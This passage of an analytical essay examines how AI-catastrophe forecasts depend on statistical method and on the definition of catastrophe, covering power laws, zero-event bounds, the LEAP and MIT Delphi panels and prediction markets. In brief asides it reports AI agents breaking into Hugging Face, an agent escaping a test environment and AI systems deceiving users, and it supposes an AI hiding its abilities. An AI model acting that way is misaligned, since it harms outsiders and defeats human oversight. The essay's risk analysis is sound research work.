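P(X > x) = (x / x₀)^−a

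Here X is the size of an event, x₀ is the smallest size at which the pattern holds, and a determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. An event ten times as large is 10^a times as rare. In the historical figures, raising the threshold from 1% to 10% of humanity cuts the rate from 2% to 0.2%, so a is about 1.

The 0.2% comes from a curve fitted to the larger set of events, so this isn't independent confirmation of the power law. The curve also doesn't fit smaller disasters. If a were 1 throughout, events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity would happen about 0.2 times a year, but the recorded rate is 0.08. Either many smaller disasters are missing from the lists or the true pattern isn't a power law.

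Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this approach to examine whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. They removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by their count, from a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. They then used the remaining attacks, the largest of which killed about 500 people, to estimate how likely an attack as large as the one on New York had been.

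A rough version of their calculation starts with the attacks that killed at least ten people, which were about 8% of the total, or 1,100. Above that level, a was about 1.4, so the share of those attacks expected to kill at least 2,749 people is (2,749 / 10)^−1.4, or about 0.00038. Multiplying by 1,100 gives 0.42 expected attacks, which means a 34% chance of at least one. Their full method, which also allows for uncertainty in a, gave 30%, or 35% when they let the starting point of the tail vary. Two other curves, which fall off faster than a power law, gave 19% and 11%. The data were not enough to determine which curve was right.

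Clauset and Woodard also estimated the chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021 at 4% to 12% if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% if there were about 2,000, and 64% to 94% if there were 10,000. The number of attacks affected the forecast even more than the choice of curve did.

One of their results shows how much the choice of class can affect the estimate. International attacks, in which attacker and target came from different countries, made up only 12% of the database but had a heavier tail. Analysed separately, they gave a 48% chance of at least one attack as large as the one on New York, which is higher than the estimate for all attacks. At least one of the two estimates must be wrong, because the full set of attacks includes the international ones. Their margins of error overlap, and the data don't show which class is better.

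The journal published the paper with comments from other researchers. One, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), criticised predictions of rare events that rely only on history. Clauset and Woodard replied in their *Rejoinder* (2014) that the sizes of attacks worldwide follow a smooth distribution, which suggests that small attacks contain information about large ones. The number of deadly attacks a year rose twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%.

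AI has no comparable record from which to estimate a. In the table below, a hypothetical forecaster assumes that AI events killing at least ten people happen once a year. The value a = 1.4 comes from data on terrorism, a = 1 from the largest historical catastrophes, and a = 0.6 from comparing catastrophes that killed at least 0.1% of humanity with those that killed at least 1%.

| a | Yearly rate, at least 1,000 deaths | Yearly rate, at least 1 million deaths |
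|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1.4 | 0.16% | 0.00001% |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40 at 1,000 deaths and by a factor of 10,000 at a million deaths. All the estimates assume that small and large AI disasters come from the same process. That assumption might be reasonable for outages of different sizes, but it would be hard to defend for an AI system that deliberately hid its abilities until it could do a great deal of harm.

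### When nothing has happened yet

A record without any events still contains some information. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a simple rule for operations that have not yet gone badly wrong. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from finding the probability p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

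(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a death can put the risk of death per operation at no more than about 1%, but can't conclude that it is zero.

The same rule is almost useless for AI catastrophes. People have used general-purpose chatbots widely for only about four years, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If no AI event has passed a forecaster's threshold in that time, the upper limit is 3/4, or 0.75 events a year. That rate would mean a 53% chance of at least one event in any given year and a 99.9% chance over ten years. The limit would fall to 1% a year only after about 300 years without an event.

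Counting in model-years instead of calendar years doesn't lower the limit on events per year. With a hundred models in use throughout, the limit would be 0.75% per model-year, which is still 0.75 events a year across all the models.

Forecasters who want a single estimate can use Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a "prior", a description of what they believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) showed that priors meant to be neutral can give very different estimates when the event has never been observed. After four years without an event, three common neutral priors give chances of 17%, 10% and zero for an event in the fifth year, because with so little data the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

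Winkler and his co-authors therefore recommend a prior based on existing knowledge. Their example is a new dye for medical scans that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. But an older dye caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a doctor who expects the new one to be similar might be 95% sure beforehand that its risk is below 0.75%. Combining that belief with the results from the 167 patients gives an estimate of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%.

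AI has no close predecessor with a track record that forecasters can use. The nearest substitute may be earlier inventions that seemed threatening, which Freitas-Groff also used as a reference class. None has caused human extinction. Under one of the supposedly neutral priors, the probability that the next invention will do so, after n harmless ones, is 0.5 / (n + 1). Counting seven broad categories of invention gives about 6%, and counting eighty separate inventions gives 0.6%. Freitas-Groff's own estimates over fifty years cover almost exactly that range. The choice of what counts as one invention can therefore change the estimate tenfold, even when none has caused extinction.

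Using the upper limit as the estimate can understate a risk, as in a case Winkler and colleagues describe. A newborn girl was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-alarm rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while a prior based on medical advice put it at 5.3%. The upper limit overstated the false-alarm rate and so understated the risk to the child. Someone forecasting AI incidents can make a similar mistake when an estimate feeds into a later calculation, so it is better to report the whole range of plausible rates.

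### Regression with very few events

Logistic regression, the method behind the Early Warning Project's model, becomes unreliable when events are rare. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, showed that it tends to make their probability too low, and worked out corrections. For a simple model, the approximate error in the constant term, which sets the overall level of risk, is:

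bias ≈ (p̄ − 0.5) / (n p̄ (1 − p̄))

Here n is the number of cases and p̄ is the share in which the event happened, so n p̄ is the number of events. When events are rare, the bias is close to −1/(2n p̄).

| Events in the data | How far the estimated odds are too low |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 1,042 | 0.05% |

The last row matches King and Zeng's dataset of wars since 1945. It has 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, and the pair was at war in 1,042 of them. Those 1,042 contain almost all the information about what leads to war, because another thousand peaceful pairs such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia would add little.

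A second correction allows for uncertainty in the model's weights and normally raises the estimated probability of a rare event. If the model gives 1% and the standard error of the log-odds is 1, the corrected probability is about 1.5%.

King and Zeng also suggest making data collection cheaper by gathering every known event and a random sample of non-events, usually no more than two to five times as many. Researchers then adjust the model's constant term to match the event's true frequency. An analyst of AI accidents could study 20 serious ones and 80 uneventful uses of AI in detail instead of millions of uses superficially. But both groups have to come from the same population. If the accidents came from newspapers and the uneventful uses from company records, the model's results might only reflect what journalists choose to report.

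These corrections require data that include some catastrophes. With none, the formula divides by zero, and ordinary logistic regression gives every case a probability of zero. Adding a prior would give a positive estimate, but the prior would then largely determine the overall level of risk. The corrections suit a threshold that a few dozen past events have passed. For AI, that threshold is probably much lower than what most people would call catastrophic.

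### What incident counts can predict

AI incidents in general are plentiful enough to model, although Sidhu and colleagues describe the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage and note that other safety-critical fields already forecast theirs. A team at a hackathon used the AI Incident Database to project the number of recorded incidents. Their Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, assumes that the expected number grows by a constant percentage each year:

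expected incidents in year t = e^(b₀ + b₁t)

The team let the growth rate change in 2021, when reports began to rise faster, and gave recent years more weight. They projected 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030, which means growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%, which is within that range.

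The model did much better than a simple average in a test on 2024, when incidents surged, but it wasn't better in every test year. It also assumes that growth never levels off. Still, a regulator could reasonably use the projection to plan how many staff it will need to read reports.

It would be a mistake to conclude that catastrophes will also become 6 to 11 times as likely. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that incident counts mix three things:

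recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of events recorded

If AI use triples, each use becomes half as dangerous, and journalists report twice as large a share of the harm, the number of reported incidents triples even though each use is safer. Total harm still rises by half.

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where analysts can separate these factors. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and state records include the miles driven. The AI Incident Database, which depends largely on news coverage, had only 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. Abraham and colleagues concluded that current reporting doesn't allow exact estimates of risk. They propose that experts instead classify each kind of harm by phase, such as "rare occurrence"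 or "rapid expansion", as health agencies do when case counts are unreliable.

Counts can also jump because of one disclosure. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays a September 2026 Axios report of tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents, most of which had caused no known harm in the real world. A few days earlier, OpenAI had spoken of dozens. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, which relies on what users choose to post on X, recorded more than 300 cases of AI systems disobeying or deceiving users in July, almost twice as many as in June. Neither count shows how much the agents' behaviour changed.

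Even a perfect count of AI incidents would mostly measure harms of a different kind from catastrophes. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* describes an analysis of 346 incidents from 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes, often used for fraud. (Stanford's total is 362, perhaps because the database keeps adding incidents for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns.) Incident 1697, a recent entry in the AI Incident Database, involved a California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. Forecasters could learn little from more incidents like these about the chance of an engineered pandemic, which would require different skills, motives and failures of security.

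Some smaller incidents, such as a near miss at a power station or an AI agent's escape from a test environment, may share causes with a much larger disaster. Counting these would be more useful for forecasting catastrophes than counting every incident in the database, especially if the database also recorded how often people used AI in those settings.

### The objection that no reference class fits

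In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to justify a probability: past cases, a reliable theory and a forecaster's judgement.

They point out that estimates of asteroid risk can draw on both data and theory, while estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have neither. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physics and data from nuclear tests help to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, possible reference classes include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but in their view none helps to predict whether people will build superintelligent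 AI and lose control of it.

The remaining option is to rely on forecasters' judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can test that judgement for very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same probabilities, except that they never go below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Telling the two apart would still take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

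Freitas-Groff offers a partial answer by combining reference classes in different ways, which gave starting probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range is too wide to settle a policy dispute, but comparing the results shows which assumptions a high or low estimate requires. For example, the estimate rises as a forecaster gives more weight to what humans did to other animals. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that choosing the weights is a judgement nobody can test.

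A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty applies in both directions. If the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They favour policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. The essay puts the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, but that is a position about what governments may do, and it doesn't make a low probability better supported than a high one.

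Evidence has also improved since 2024. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI systems can attack outsiders without anyone telling them to. This is evidence about one step that many extinction scenarios require, though it doesn't give a probability of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and their objection weakens as the severity threshold falls. At 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, forecasters can start from records of cyberattacks, industrial accidents and software failures. They still have to estimate what AI adds, but some forecasts will resolve within a few years and show which forecasters do this well. Between a thousand and a million deaths, forecasters depend increasingly on extrapolation, and the choice of *a* can change the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

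The objection is strongest for the death of a tenth of humanity or more. History has very few cases on that scale, and none involved AI. For extinction, extrapolation fails too. Extending the power law with a = 1 from 10% to 100% of humanity gives a yearly extinction risk of 0.02%. But our species has survived for about 300,000 years, and the rule of three puts the upper limit at 0.001% a year, twenty times lower. That limit has weaknesses too, because only a species that survived could calculate it, and it covers past dangers rather than new ones such as AI. Invented scenarios of the kind *Dark Speculation* proposes can suggest what to look for at this level, but they don't supply the missing frequencies.

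### Separating evidence from ignorance

If the main problem is ignorance, a single probability may hide it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, compares the problem to a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The evidence for rolling a star is therefore 1/6, but the three unseen sides could also have stars, so its plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to name a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

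Lohn calls the first figure Belief and the second Plausibility. For AI, he suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N), and their ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. The ordinary probability is C / (C + N), so two experts can give the same probability while reporting very different levels of ignorance.

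| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

The difference also matters when an analyst combines forecasts. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts' combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard method gives about 4%. An analyst who knew only the 15% and the 20% could not tell which result was right.

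Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and that it won't. The answers could show whether experts disagree about the case for catastrophe, the case against it or how much anyone knows.

The method has drawbacks, several of which Lohn acknowledges. Different rules for combining experts' estimates give different answers, and some produce paradoxes. Experts have less practice giving these numbers than probabilities, and the numbers still depend on judgement. A government comparing a policy's expected costs and benefits also needs something close to a probability, because it could justify almost any decision if it knew only that a catastrophe had a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%.

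Lohn also sets aside how much destruction makes an event catastrophic, so experts who report ignorance may partly be unsure what the question means. Asking for the three numbers at several stated thresholds would avoid this. An expert might report fairly strong evidence for a threshold of 50 deaths and almost complete ignorance for a threshold of a billion, and a single answer about "catastrophe" would hide that difference.

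## How published forecasts differ with the definition used

Published forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 or soon after range from 0.01%, for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, to 75%, for an AI malfunction killing at least 100 people or doing at least $1 billion of damage. Much of that gap comes from the choice of event, and the rest from who answered, when they answered and how they were asked.

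### One panel, two events

The clearest comparisons come from asking the same people about several events, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), panellists answer monthly surveys, and disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the forecasts, so the forecasts behind each median vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts (97 think-tank staff, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

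Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One question was about an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 "causing the deaths of at least 50 people or $100 billion in damages". The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

Panellists also estimated the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of this catastrophe by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. These estimates are about a sixtieth and a twelfth of the 62% that the same experts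 gave for the earlier event.

The comparison isn't exact, because the 62% forecast isn't conditional on any particular speed of progress. Combining the 1% and the 5% requires a probability of rapid progress. If that probability were 50%, the result would be about 3%. An earlier LEAP question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for reality, so the answers aren't direct estimates of that probability. The institute revised its report after readers objected that it had presented the answers as ordinary probabilities.

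The causal test was also loose. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the larger catastrophe "AI-related" in one place and "directly caused by AI" in another, and the panellists' written reasons suggest that the difference mattered. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main non-AI threats were substantial on their own. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Two people who agree about the chance of a nuclear war could still report different shares if only one of them attributes a war to AI when AI helped choose the targets.

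### The same definition four years earlier

The institute had already used the 10% threshold in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 forecasters, including 80 superforecasters, worked in teams and competed for prizes by giving good written reasons. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon, so for the later dates the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted other participants' forecasts.

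| Median chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out, but the experts' figures from 2022 look much like those from 2026. For 2100, the 2022 figure is higher than the LEAP figure in either scenario. About 30 AI specialists answered in 2022, while LEAP's experts include economists and think-tank staff, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

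The tournament also had a stricter question, about AI causing human extinction or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The experts' estimate for 2100 was 3% instead of 12%, a quarter as high. Their estimate for 2030 was 0.02% instead of 0.35%, about an eighteenth as high. The superforecasters' estimates fell to about a sixth for 2100 and a hundredth for 2030. The stricter threshold therefore lowered estimates by the largest proportion over the shortest period, perhaps because forecasters thought extinction would need more advanced AI than was likely to exist by 2030.

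With the same definition, experts gave a probability 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about six times theirs for 2100. Superforecasters gave the higher figure on LEAP's 50-death question, so experts are not consistently the more worried group.

The Forecasting Research Institute later tested whether discussion could close the gap. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. It left out permanent dystopia because it couldn't write satisfactory resolution criteria for one. The "concerned" group, all domain experts, started at 25% and ended at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, ended at 0.12%. The groups had worked together on the same question, so a difference in definitions can hardly explain why the concerned group's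 final estimate was more than 160 times the skeptical group's.

### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the expert study behind MIT's ranking of AI risks. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed every round. They rated 24 risks, from false information to AI pursuing its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

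For each risk, MIT FutureTech asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030, assuming that governments and companies took no additional measures against it. The experts divided 100 points among five levels, which the study defined for ten types of harm. Three of the ten types are below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
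|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than a million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

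On average, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for concentration of power. When experts assumed that governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the top figure fell to 12%, and five risks were still above 10%.

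These are separate estimates for each risk, and the study didn't ask for the chance that at least one of them would turn catastrophic. If the risks were independent, with 18 at exactly 10% and the other six at 5%, that chance would be:

1 − 0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ = 89%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helped make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. But the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the highest single figure, so the experts' answers imply at least 21.5%.

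That is far above the tournament's 0.35% for 2030, but the tournament required the death of about 800 million people, and the Delphi study only a million. If death tolls followed the flattest of the power laws discussed earlier, with a = 0.6, events meeting the Delphi study's threshold would be about 55 times as frequent as those meeting the tournament's. Multiplying 0.35% by 55 gives 19%. The exponent is little more than a guess for AI, but the calculation shows that the two results could be compatible.

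### A milder event with a lower probability

The definition can't reconcile the Delphi study with LEAP so easily. Assuming that a harm event does happen by 2050, LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Their probability for an event by 2031 is therefore roughly:

0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155

LEAP's probability is about 15%, compared with 21.5% for the top Delphi risk. Yet LEAP's event requires only 50 deaths, while a Delphi catastrophe requires more than a million. The financial threshold is $100 billion in both. Any single AI-driven event that passed the Delphi threshold for deaths or money would almost certainly count for LEAP too, so a consistent forecaster should give LEAP's event the higher probability. LEAP's probability should also be higher because its question covers all 24 Delphi risks, while the 21.5% covers only one.

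The 15% is rough, because the product of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance by 2050 at 20%, 62% and 90%, and the share of that chance that falls before 2031 at 10%, 25% and 60%. The medians match LEAP's, but the median chance by 2031 could be from 6.2% to 22.5%, depending on which expert gave which share. Even 22.5% would be surprisingly low for an event that much milder.

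### Losses that build up, and losses without a price

LEAP asked about one event, while the Delphi study asked how much harm a risk would cause over five years, whether or not it came from a single incident. Comments from the Delphi experts suggest that this difference mattered a great deal. One wrote that cyberattacks using AI already exceed a catastrophic level of "$20b per year", and another wrote much the same about scams. The scale has no $20 billion level, so they had probably spread a $100 billion threshold over the five years. A third expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the loss would be "catastrophic" even in a future that was good for most people.

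In LEAP's own forecasts, cybercrime losses can pass $100 billion when added up over several years. If AI progress is slow, its median expert expects the FBI to record losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Interpolating linearly between those years gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI accounted for about 60% of that total, the losses it caused would reach LEAP's $100 billion threshold for a "catastrophic" loss without any single attack coming close to it. The FBI's figures leave out most losses in other countries.

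The Delphi definition is broader still because it includes intangible harms, so a global collapse of democracy would count even without any deaths. A LEAP question gives some idea of how much this might add. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two more would join them by 2040. Four authoritarian states among the top ten would be much less severe than a global collapse of democracy, and 2040 is ten years after the Delphi study's end date. LEAP's experts would therefore probably give much less than 18% to a political catastrophe by 2030.

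Accumulated financial loss seems to explain the high figures better, at least for cyberattacks and fraud. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on financial harm because it was easy to quantify. They didn't ask experts to split their points by type of harm, so nobody can calculate how much of the 21.5% came from financial harm.

### Different experts and different averages

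The two panels may also have different beliefs. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk, some of them volunteered for the study, and each rated the dangers in their own field. Saeri and colleagues accept that these factors could have raised the estimates. Such effects can be large. In the tournament, the five AI experts who were best at predicting other people's answers put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all the AI experts.

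The studies also averaged their answers differently. LEAP reports medians, while the Delphi study reports means, which a few high answers can raise considerably. If seven out of ten experts said 5% and three said 60%, the median would be 5% but the mean would be 21.5%, the same as the top Delphi figure. The real answers may not be so lopsided, but Saeri and colleagues say that experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give the catastrophic level. Their data are public, so an analyst could calculate the medians and see how much of the gap remains.

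### Dividing probability among categories

The layout of a question can change the answer even if everyone understands it in the same way. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge how strongly the evidence supports a description of an event, rather than the event itself. In their "support theory", the judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

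Breaking a description into parts, or "unpacking" it, tends to raise its total support because the parts bring to mind possibilities that people had overlooked. In one experiment, students put the chance that a random death had a natural cause at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and gave 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

Listing some possibilities in detail can also lead people to assign too little probability to the rest. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. When they removed several branches, the share assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47% to cover the missing causes. It rose only to 14%. An AI forecast with a detailed list of pathways and a single row for everything else could easily give that row too little probability.

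Partition dependence is a related effect. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that people's estimates depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. Asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, people tend to think of two outcomes, yes and no, which pulls their answers towards one half. Asked whether the week's highest temperature will fall on Sunday, they tend to think of seven days, which pulls their answers towards one seventh. Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) concluded that people start by giving each listed option an equal share and then adjust too little. A simple version of this is:

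stated probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

where n is the number of options and w is the strength of the pull. With the Delphi study's five levels, 1/n is 20%. An expert who believed that the chance of catastrophe was 5%, but adjusted only halfway, would state 12.5%. With ten levels the same expert would state 7.5%.

This might explain why so many of the Delphi figures lie between 10% and 20%, but there is good evidence that it isn't the whole explanation:

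- Some experts moved far from an even split. For discrimination, one gave 70 points to "substantial" harm, 30 to "severe" and none to "catastrophic". Another gave two of the levels only 0.1% each.
- An even split would give an average severity of 3 on the five-point scale, but the five most severe risks averaged 3.44 to 3.49.
- A pull towards 20% can't raise an average belief from below 20% to 21.5%, although the margin of error around that figure does include 20%.
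- The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% when experts assumed better precautions, with the same five levels in front of them.

Fox and Clemen also found that partition dependence was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, though even leading specialists in decision analysis showed some. A weaker form of the bias is compatible with most of this evidence. For example, an expert who ruled out the two lowest levels and split the points evenly among the other three would give 33% to catastrophe. Partition dependence probably raised some of the lower estimates, but it explains the highest ones less convincingly.

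Unpacking a risk into separate causes doesn't always inflate the total, and there is no sign that it did in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9.05%. Their separate estimates for AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and natural hazards other than disease add up to about 8%, which leaves roughly 1% for everything else. The sum is only approximate because it adds medians, and the biological figures came from a separate survey.

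### Thresholds and clauses on prediction sites

The two Metaculus questions about an AI malfunction before 2032 differ mainly in their thresholds. Both exclude disasters that people ordered or caused through negligence, such as failing to monitor the system.

| Threshold, in 2021 dollars | Early 2025 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $1 billion | 80% | 75% (November) |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 25% | 40% (October) |

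The 75% is the median of 135 forecasters on Metaculus, where the mean was 64%. The 40% appeared in a list beside Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023). Every event that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one, so the autumn 2025 forecasts implied about a 35% chance of a disaster between the two, down from 55% at the start of the year. Forecasters had hardly changed their estimate for at least a small disaster, but they now thought a larger one was more likely.

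Saeri and colleagues cite the Metaculus question with the higher threshold as evidence that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This is weak support, because the question's death threshold is a thousandth of theirs. The Metaculus forecast is also hard to reconcile with LEAP's. An AI malfunction that killed 1,000 people or did $200 billion of damage would also count as a harm event for LEAP, so LEAP's experts should give their event a higher probability over the same period. Instead, they gave it about 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, compared with 40% on Metaculus by the end of 2031. The definitions don't explain this difference, so it must come from the forecasters, the date or the form of the question.

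The clauses vary more on Manifold, where people trade on questions that other users write. One question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, excludes ordinary software bugs and damage that builds up over several incidents. But one of its qualifying examples is a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves, which would normally mean 100 deaths at different times and places. Traders could reasonably bet on opposite sides depending on whether they relied on the rule or the example.

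In early 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of an AI disaster before 2030 with at least a million deaths or $100 billion of damage at 32%, counting deliberate misuse. The Delphi study used almost the same thresholds for deaths and money, which suggests that its 21.5% estimate isn't extraordinary for a definition that large financial losses alone can satisfy.

A separate Manifold series required the AI itself to act maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement. In that series, the probability was higher for 10,000 deaths (56%) than for 1,000 (55%). Each of those two markets had fewer than 15 traders, compared with 28 for the one on 100,000 deaths, so one person's bet could have caused the error.

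Two markets can also give different probabilities for the same event. In early 2025, the chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 stood at 13% on one Manifold market and 5% on another. Nobody could collect winnings after human extinction, so traders on an ordinary market have good reason to bet on "no". The 13% market avoided this by closing early and returning everyone's stakes, so its traders were really betting on how its price would move. The two markets may also have attracted different people.

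The effect of a malfunction clause is easier to see within one set of estimates. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates the risk that advanced AI will contribute to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, and divides that risk by route and by whether civilisation could recover.

| | People lose control of AI | Other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
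| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The forecast for all routes and outcomes is 26%. With the same beliefs, the forecast would be 9.1% if the definition were limited to loss of control, and 5.7%, less than a quarter as high, if it also required the damage to be permanent.

### What happens to the definition in the news

Readers often see a forecast without its definition. The University of Queensland (2026), which worked on the Delphi study with MIT, described the result as at least a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The "or" means that any one of these outcomes counts, but a reader could miss that the 10% applies to each of 18 risks separately.

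Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or do "mass harm that could kill millions". This wording omits the financial and political conditions and counts gaining a capability as a catastrophe. Many readers would take it to mean a 20% chance of millions of deaths, which the experts never estimated. If, for instance, three-quarters of the experts' 21.5% came from financial and intangible harms alone, the chance of more than a million deaths would be about 5%.

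## Writing, testing and revising a scope definition

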